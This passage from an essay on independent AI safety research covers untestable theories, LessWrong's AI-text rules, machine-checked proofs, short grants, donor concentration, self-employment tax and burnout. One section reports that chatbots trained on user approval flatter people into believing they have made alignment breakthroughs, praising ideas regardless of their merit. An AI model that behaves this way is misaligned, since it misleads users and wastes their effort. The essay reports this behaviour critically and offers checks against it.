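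The two sides come closest to a real test in the discussion of *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 LessWrong post that warns against building theories on top of other theories. One commenter asked why theorists who claim to describe any possible agent hadn't applied their mathematics to existing language models, for example by checking whether Gemini updates its beliefs the way a particular theory describes. Defenders replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that experimenters often don't know whether their own results are relevant. Both points are true, but a theory that covers all agents ought to cover existing ones. If it fails on them, its author should be able to explain why it would work on their successors. Researchers can already test some theorists' ideas on today's networks, such as Wentworth's hypothesis that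 different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts.

### Chatbots and false breakthroughs

A newcomer can now drift into an untestable theory in days, with a chatbot supplying the vocabulary and encouragement. In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (July 2025), Justis Mills describes users who believe they have discovered a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and the models are very good at inferring what a particular user wants. If a user seems to want a research triumph, the chatbot plays the role of an assistant helping to achieve one. Mills thought the chatbot's praise was unrelated to the quality of the idea, and that asking for brutal honesty only made it attack everything.

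That judgment was about the models of mid-2025. Current models are much better researchers and can find real mistakes. But even an excellent critic can find little to refute in a theory with no definite claims, and a user who wants approval can keep asking until they get it.

In September 2025 the LessWrong user eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, which offers a set of checks for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. It advises them to start by giving the theory to a different model with no memory of earlier conversations, without revealing whose it is, and to decide beforehand how much its verdict will count. They shouldn't then take a bad verdict back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away. Next, they should register a specific prediction and run an experiment that could prove it false. Only then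 should they write the shortest possible version and ask people for comments.

A commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment. They preferred to ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the work to make the idea useful to others. Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but feared that people who had fooled themselves would claim any exception applied to them. The strict rule is probably safer for those people, though it would be a poor rule for judging theorists in general.

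LessWrong's moderators see many of these theories. In a standard rejection message, they tell writers that AI essays arrive every day and that they lack time to review them all thoroughly. The site's 2025 policy bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. In March 2026 LessWrong tightened enforcement for established users too. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must go in a marked block, and software automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. Authors may still use models to find facts and develop arguments if they write the words themselves. The moderators want readers to be able to ask an author why they believe a sentence and get a real answer. The EA Forum (2026) has taken a milder approach since July, automatically labelling posts according to their detector score.

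These rules save readers' time, but they filter by who wrote the prose, so they can reject a good theory written in a chatbot's style and let through a bad one in its author's own words. Authors also don't learn from an automatic rejection whether their theory is wrong, and those already inclined to feel misunderstood may take it as further proof that they are.

### What a machine-checked proof can settle

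Eggsyntax exempted pure mathematics from the demand for an experiment but said that mathematicians need some other source of feedback. Proof assistants such as Lean now provide one. The theorist writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and results it has already accepted, rejecting the proof if a step is missing. AI models can now write formal proofs of research-level theorems, so a theorist who can't find a qualified reader can still find out whether an argument holds.

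The program can't check whether the theorem has anything to do with alignment. A proof might show that any agent satisfying a certain condition will never resist being shut down, but perhaps no trained neural network satisfies the condition, or the formal definition of "resist" leaves out talking the operator out of pressing the button. If the assumptions contradict one another, no agent satisfies them, and the theorem is true but applies to nothing. The doctoral student whose safety result drew so little comment had a similar problem. The proof had passed peer review, but the student and a reader disagreed about its assumptions.

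Formal proof does make those disputes easier, because a critic can trust the proof and read only the definitions and the theorem, which may take an afternoon instead of a month. But a theorist can also deflect every doubt about relevance by pointing out that the computer accepted the proof.

### Three invented cases

A theorist with three years of unpublished notes may or may not be becoming a crank. If the notes contain several abandoned versions of the theory, with the reason each one failed, and a friend's counterexample made her rewrite the latest, she can still be corrected. Funders may be unable to assess her work, but that is a problem of legibility. If the theory has only ever grown, and she won't show it to anyone until it is complete, the risk that she is becoming a crank is high. To help tell these cases apart, a funder or colleague could ask her to state one result in ordinary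 language and say what would refute it.

Suppose a newcomer has spent two weeks building a grand theory of alignment with an enthusiastic chatbot. The theory uses invented terms and makes no predictions, and nobody else has read it. He isn't a crank yet, because he hasn't had a chance to respond to criticism. He then gives the theory to a fresh model as a stranger's work and gets back the criticism that its central claim has no definite meaning. If he tries to make the claim precise and drops it when he can't, he has only lost two weeks. But he is becoming a crank if he goes back to the first chatbot for reassurance and concludes that the second wasn't deep enough to understand the theory.

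The last case is an experimenter who thinks most of the field is mistaken about how AI models form goals. She has no employer and few supporters, but she publishes her code, her data and a description of the result that would have proved her wrong. Anyone with a modest computing budget can rerun the experiment, and when somebody gets a different answer, she looks for the error. Her crank risk is low, even though she works alone and holds an unpopular view. Her experiment may still be unimportant, and rerunning it won't show whether its findings about a small model apply to a much more capable one.

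## Short grants, personal costs and burnout

The critics' remaining charge is that independent research is precarious, even for a researcher who tests her ideas carefully. This charge combines uncertain income, the paperwork of self-employment and psychological strain, which need different remedies. A two-year grant would ease worries about rent but wouldn't provide health insurance, and a good accountant could help with the paperwork but not much with loneliness.

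### What a six-month grant does to research

Suppose a researcher gets a six-month grant that starts in January, and her funder takes two months to decide on renewals. To avoid a gap in her income, she has to apply by the end of April. If she spent two weeks settling in and another two writing the application, she has three months of research to describe, and she doesn't yet have most of the results she promised. If the funder says no, she finds out at the end of June, when the money runs out. To have three months to look for a job, she would have to apply at the end of January.

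A two-month wait for a funding decision is realistic. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for projects on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, promises a final decision within eight weeks, though most of its grants are over $100,000. The Transformative AI Fund is about as slow, but BlueDot is much faster. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (Jonas_, 2021) announced that the LTFF aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and on all of them within 42. The LTFF had switched to fixed rounds by February 2025, and it closed in 2026. Someone planning a multi-year project can't assume that a funder will keep the same timetable, or even keep making grants.

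The early deadline favours quick work that is easy to assess, which strengthens the incentive Wentworth described to choose tractable problems. A small publishable project on the side can protect a theorist who spends those months discovering why an idea fails, but it takes time from her main project.

Long projects also need several renewals in a row. Suppose each renewal has a 70 percent chance. A three-year project on six-month grants needs five renewals, and the chance of getting them all is about 17 percent. With one-year grants it needs two, and the chance is 49 percent. The real odds are probably better, since a funder that has renewed a grant twice has some reason to do so again, and a rejected researcher can apply elsewhere. Still, the need for repeated renewals is a serious problem for the claim that independence lets people pursue long, uncertain projects. Wentworth's favourable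 account of living on grants came from someone who kept receiving them. An employee with a permanent post and some freedom to choose projects may be better placed to spend three years on an obscure idea.

One researcher described running out of funders in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), a LessWrong post about his four-year attempt to enter the field. Paul Christiano had helped him get nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, a smaller grantmaker, then rejected his applications. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

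He had settled on $5,000 a month, which seemed a lot compared with student life but little compared with a software developer's pay. Nine months at that rate, spread over a year, comes to $3,750 a month. This had to cover his social insurance, time off for accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without a grant.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* doesn't blame the funders. The researcher thought his results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could vouch for him to the two funds. He said people had treated him well and that readers shouldn't give up on alignment. The funders may have been right not to renew a weak project. But he had less than a year of paid work in which to produce results and find people to vouch for him, and rejections from two funders were enough to end the attempt. More funders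 make personal grants now than in 2020, so someone in his position would have more places to apply.

### Longer grants and graduate school

The obvious remedy is to make grants longer, but funders would then have less money for other people and find it harder to stop paying for a project that wasn't making progress. They may also worry about encouraging people to spend years on work that doesn't suit them.

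In an old EA Forum thread about EA Funds, a critic of the LTFF said that this last worry applies even more to graduate school. The fund was paying some graduate students to advance their careers, including some who weren't directly working on the long-term future, and the critic thought this signalled that graduate school was the default path. The critic argued that if a doctorate is five to ten times as risky as a spell of independent research, a fund that wants to protect people from bad commitments should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for a doctorate.

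A fund manager replied that risk doesn't rise in proportion to time, because many people leave a PhD when it turns out to be a poor fit. The manager hadn't made a detailed count, but thought the LTFF funded far more people for independent research than for graduate school. The manager was personally more hesitant to recommend graduate school, and thought that no path was a great default but that a doctorate was a fine choice for some people.

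The critic accepted the point about quitting and suggested telling independent researchers that they, too, could stop at any time and return the remaining money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times. The suggestion is a good answer to the worry about trapping people, and it weakens the case for short grants. But it doesn't help a funder whose grantee is making no progress and doesn't want to stop. A two-year grant that the funder could end with six months' notice would solve that problem and still give the researcher time to find a job.

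Defenders of independent research also say that grants are easier to get than many academic posts. They are clearly easier to apply for. An applicant can fill in a form in under an hour and doesn't need a doctorate, while a candidate for a lectureship usually needs a PhD, publications and often several years as a postdoc. But the success rate isn't always better, as the heavily oversubscribed grantmaking.ai round shows. Academic support can also last longer. A funded PhD student can often expect several years of it, and a permanent post can last a career, whereas someone with a six-month grant has to start applying again within months.

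### Dependence on a few fortunes

A researcher who applies to several funders is still exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies, because much of the money comes from people who own shares in them. Austin Chen of Manifund raised the problem in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), a list of questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 that he published the following month. He asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves.

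That is a guess. The question about exposure matters more, because it doesn't depend on the exact odds. Chen suspected that two of the field's biggest individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI, as AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation do. A crash could therefore hit many funders at once. One commenter on his questions thought this might be tolerable, since safety funding would matter much less if AI had stalled. That may be right for the field as a whole, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose grant is due for renewal that month, especially if the crash also hurts the wider economy and the job market.

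Funding is currently growing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the chief executive of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only some of the projected $40 billion would go to AI safety.

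Even a large increase in funding might not help individuals much, because so few people decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, and expected them soon to be directing more than $1 billion a year. Divided among 60 people, that is almost $17 million each. To give that away in grants of $63,000, the average for BlueDot's larger personal grants, each grantmaker would have to make about 265 a year, more than one every working day. This time pressure gives them a strong reason to make larger grants to organisations instead. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to give out because there are too few people to assess proposals. BlueDot's hundreds of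 small grants suggest that a funder can avoid this problem with a quick, standard process, but that leaves many independent researchers dependent on BlueDot.

Organisations face the same risk of a funding crash, but they can often keep several months of reserves and warn staff before cutting jobs. Independent researchers have only their own savings, which have to be larger if all their possible funders might run short at the same time.

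### Tax and health insurance

In 2022 someone in mid-career asked on the EA Forum how people on grants managed their finances. A friend had suggested that the questioner become a full-time researcher and blogger, an idea the questioner found enticing but "somewhat insane". The questioner asked whether people expected to keep winning grants until they retired, how they handled tax, healthcare, disability insurance and pensions, and whether they could raise a family this way. The questioner also doubted that some funders, such as the FTX Future Fund, could make long commitments. The fund collapsed with FTX that November, and some grantees never got money they had been promised.

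The most practical answer was that a grantee is essentially a freelancer and can use the usual freelance advice. In the United States, the first surprise for a new freelancer is usually self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. Employees pay 7.65 percent of their wages towards these, and their employers pay the same. Self-employed people pay both halves, 15.3 percent, on 92.35 percent of their net earnings.

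Suppose a researcher with no business expenses receives $80,000 and has to treat it all as self-employment income. Self-employment tax would apply to $73,880 of it and come to about $11,300. An employee with a salary of $80,000 would have about $6,100 in payroll tax withheld. Both would also owe income tax, although the researcher could first deduct half the self-employment tax.

The difference of about $5,200 partly reflects an unfair comparison, since the employer also pays $6,100 on top of the salary. An employer with only $80,000 to spend on salary and payroll tax could offer a salary of about $74,300, and the two halves of the tax would total almost $11,400. Self-employment isn't taxed much more heavily than employment, but a grant of $80,000 is worth less than a salary of $80,000, so applicants who base their budgets on their old salary will ask for too little.

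How a grant is taxed depends on its terms, not on whether the agreement calls it a "grant". Self-employment tax will usually apply if the researcher has to provide services in return or does the work as a business. A fellowship that requires no services is generally subject to income tax but not self-employment tax. Self-employed people generally have to pay tax in instalments during the year, because no employer withholds it for them. It's worth asking the funder and a tax adviser how a grant will be taxed before spending the money.

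Health insurance can cost even more than the extra tax. KFF, a health policy research organisation, estimates that a mid-priced "benchmark" plan on the public insurance marketplaces costs a 40-year-old roughly $7,500 in 2026, though prices vary widely between states. Since the enhanced federal subsidies expired at the end of 2025, a single person with this income has had to pay the full price. In KFF's 2025 survey of employers, workers with individual cover paid an average of $1,440 a year towards it, and their employers paid most of the rest.

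The extra tax and premium together leave the researcher about $11,000 a year worse off than the employee. Deductions for half the self-employment tax and for the premiums reduce the gap to roughly $9,000 for a single person, and other deductions may reduce it further. These figures exclude an employer's pension contributions, paid holidays and sick leave. The health insurance problem is specific to the United States. A researcher in Britain, for example, is covered by the National Health Service with or without an employer.

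### What a fiscal sponsor can do

A researcher can hand some of this work to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers grants for people or projects without their own legal entity. The researcher can then get money from funders that can only give to charities, and donors can claim tax relief. Under the fullest arrangement, the project becomes part of the charity, which keeps the accounts, signs the contracts and may put the researcher on its payroll with benefits. Under a lighter one, the charity passes the money on and the researcher remains self-employed, with the same tax and insurance problems.

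Sponsors commonly charge 5 to 10 percent of a grant, or $4,000 to $8,000 on $80,000. That may be a good deal for a researcher who gets payroll and health insurance in return, but it's much less attractive to one who only needs a bank transfer and a receipt. The sponsor is also legally responsible for how the money is spent, so the researcher has to accept its rules on expenses and contracts.

Manifund, which was still operating in November 2026, offers something close to the lighter version. Donors give to its charity, which pays the projects. Ashgro specialises in administering AI safety projects, and a later comment under *I'm leaving AI alignment* points to several of them among the 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed by Tallinn. Sponsors can also shut down. Open Collective Foundation, a large American one, did so in 2024, and its projects had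 to find other arrangements.

A sponsor doesn't find the next grant or make the current one last longer. It usually doesn't provide a supervisor either, so a researcher paid through one can still have nobody to tell them that their project is a mistake.

### Burnout and its causes

The most recent figures on strain come from a survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, which Spencer Greenberg discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. The typical respondent reported six psychological problems. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common, at 68 percent, followed by imposter syndrome at 60 percent and burnout at 59 percent. Loneliness or isolation affected 32 percent. Just over half said their problems had reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to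 have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were still functioning but struggled to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits.

These numbers can't establish that independence harms people. Respondents chose to take part, and people with problems may have been more willing to. The published results don't separate independent researchers from employees, or people working on AI safety from those working on other causes. They therefore can't show whether independent researchers were lonelier, though loneliness is the problem one would most expect from working alone.

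Commenters on an EA Forum post about the survey disagreed about what caused the distress it reported. One suspected that the usual explanation, that people suffer because they are confronting the possible end of humanity, was partly true but also flattering. The commenter thought that ordinary features of ambitious workplaces, such as long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, might explain much of the distress, and had asked a chatbot for comparable figures from early academic careers. In an international survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis covering more than 15,000 PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24 percent, while 29 percent of people in the AI safety survey reported hopelessness or depression. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison,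 but the figures are little evidence that AI safety is unusually bad for mental health.

Someone else objected that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety is well funded. If AI safety produces similar distress without those pressures, the stakes are probably part of the cause. That would also be a reason to offer support designed for people who think about catastrophe all day.

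The first commenter replied that AI safety has many of the same pressures. A 2025 estimate, probably an undercount, put full-time staff at self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100. Organisers of training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many of those places last only weeks or months, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but many more people seem to pass through temporary positions each year than there are permanent jobs for them. The commenter also pointed to unemployment among fellows after the MATS extension, and noted that postdocs, though insecure too, usually plan in years instead of months.

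The same commenter cited a dataset of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, compiled by hand from LinkedIn profiles. Of these alumni, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards. The compiler thought it inefficient that more than a tenth went on to another programme, while a reader compared doing several fellowships to students doing several internships before they graduate.

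The dataset is weaker evidence of an insecure labour market than it first appears. Those totals imply that only about 13 people, or 2 percent, did another fellowship both before and after, so most alumni weren't moving endlessly from one fellowship to the next. About 80 percent still seemed to be working in AI safety, but this rough estimate was made partly with AI tools and doesn't distinguish a permanent job from a three-month grant. The profiles also cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field may be less likely to list a fellowship.

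People on short grants should report more strain than colleagues with permanent jobs who believe equally strongly in the dangers of AI if insecurity is the main cause, and about the same strain if the stakes are. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Both causes could also contribute, since someone who thinks the next few years are decisive may find it harder to take a week off, and harder still with a renewal application due.

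Having a job and colleagues doesn't reliably prevent burnout either. In the summer of 2026, a participant in a residency at Constellation, an office where staff from many AI safety organisations work, described another resident who was well connected and planned to make a major life change for the field, but who quickly burned out and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. People talked about AI over lunch, at home with their housemates and at parties, and the resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life. An independent researcher who lives elsewhere and has friends in other professions may find it easier to stop thinking about work.

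Independent researchers have no employer to provide sick pay or counselling, and no manager to notice when something is wrong. Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs free peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, but its operations lead said that many people who could benefit never hear of them, because it mostly advertises on forums, in Slack channels and through organisations it already knows. Applicants can also ask funders to include therapy or coaching in a grant, but that support ends when the grant does.
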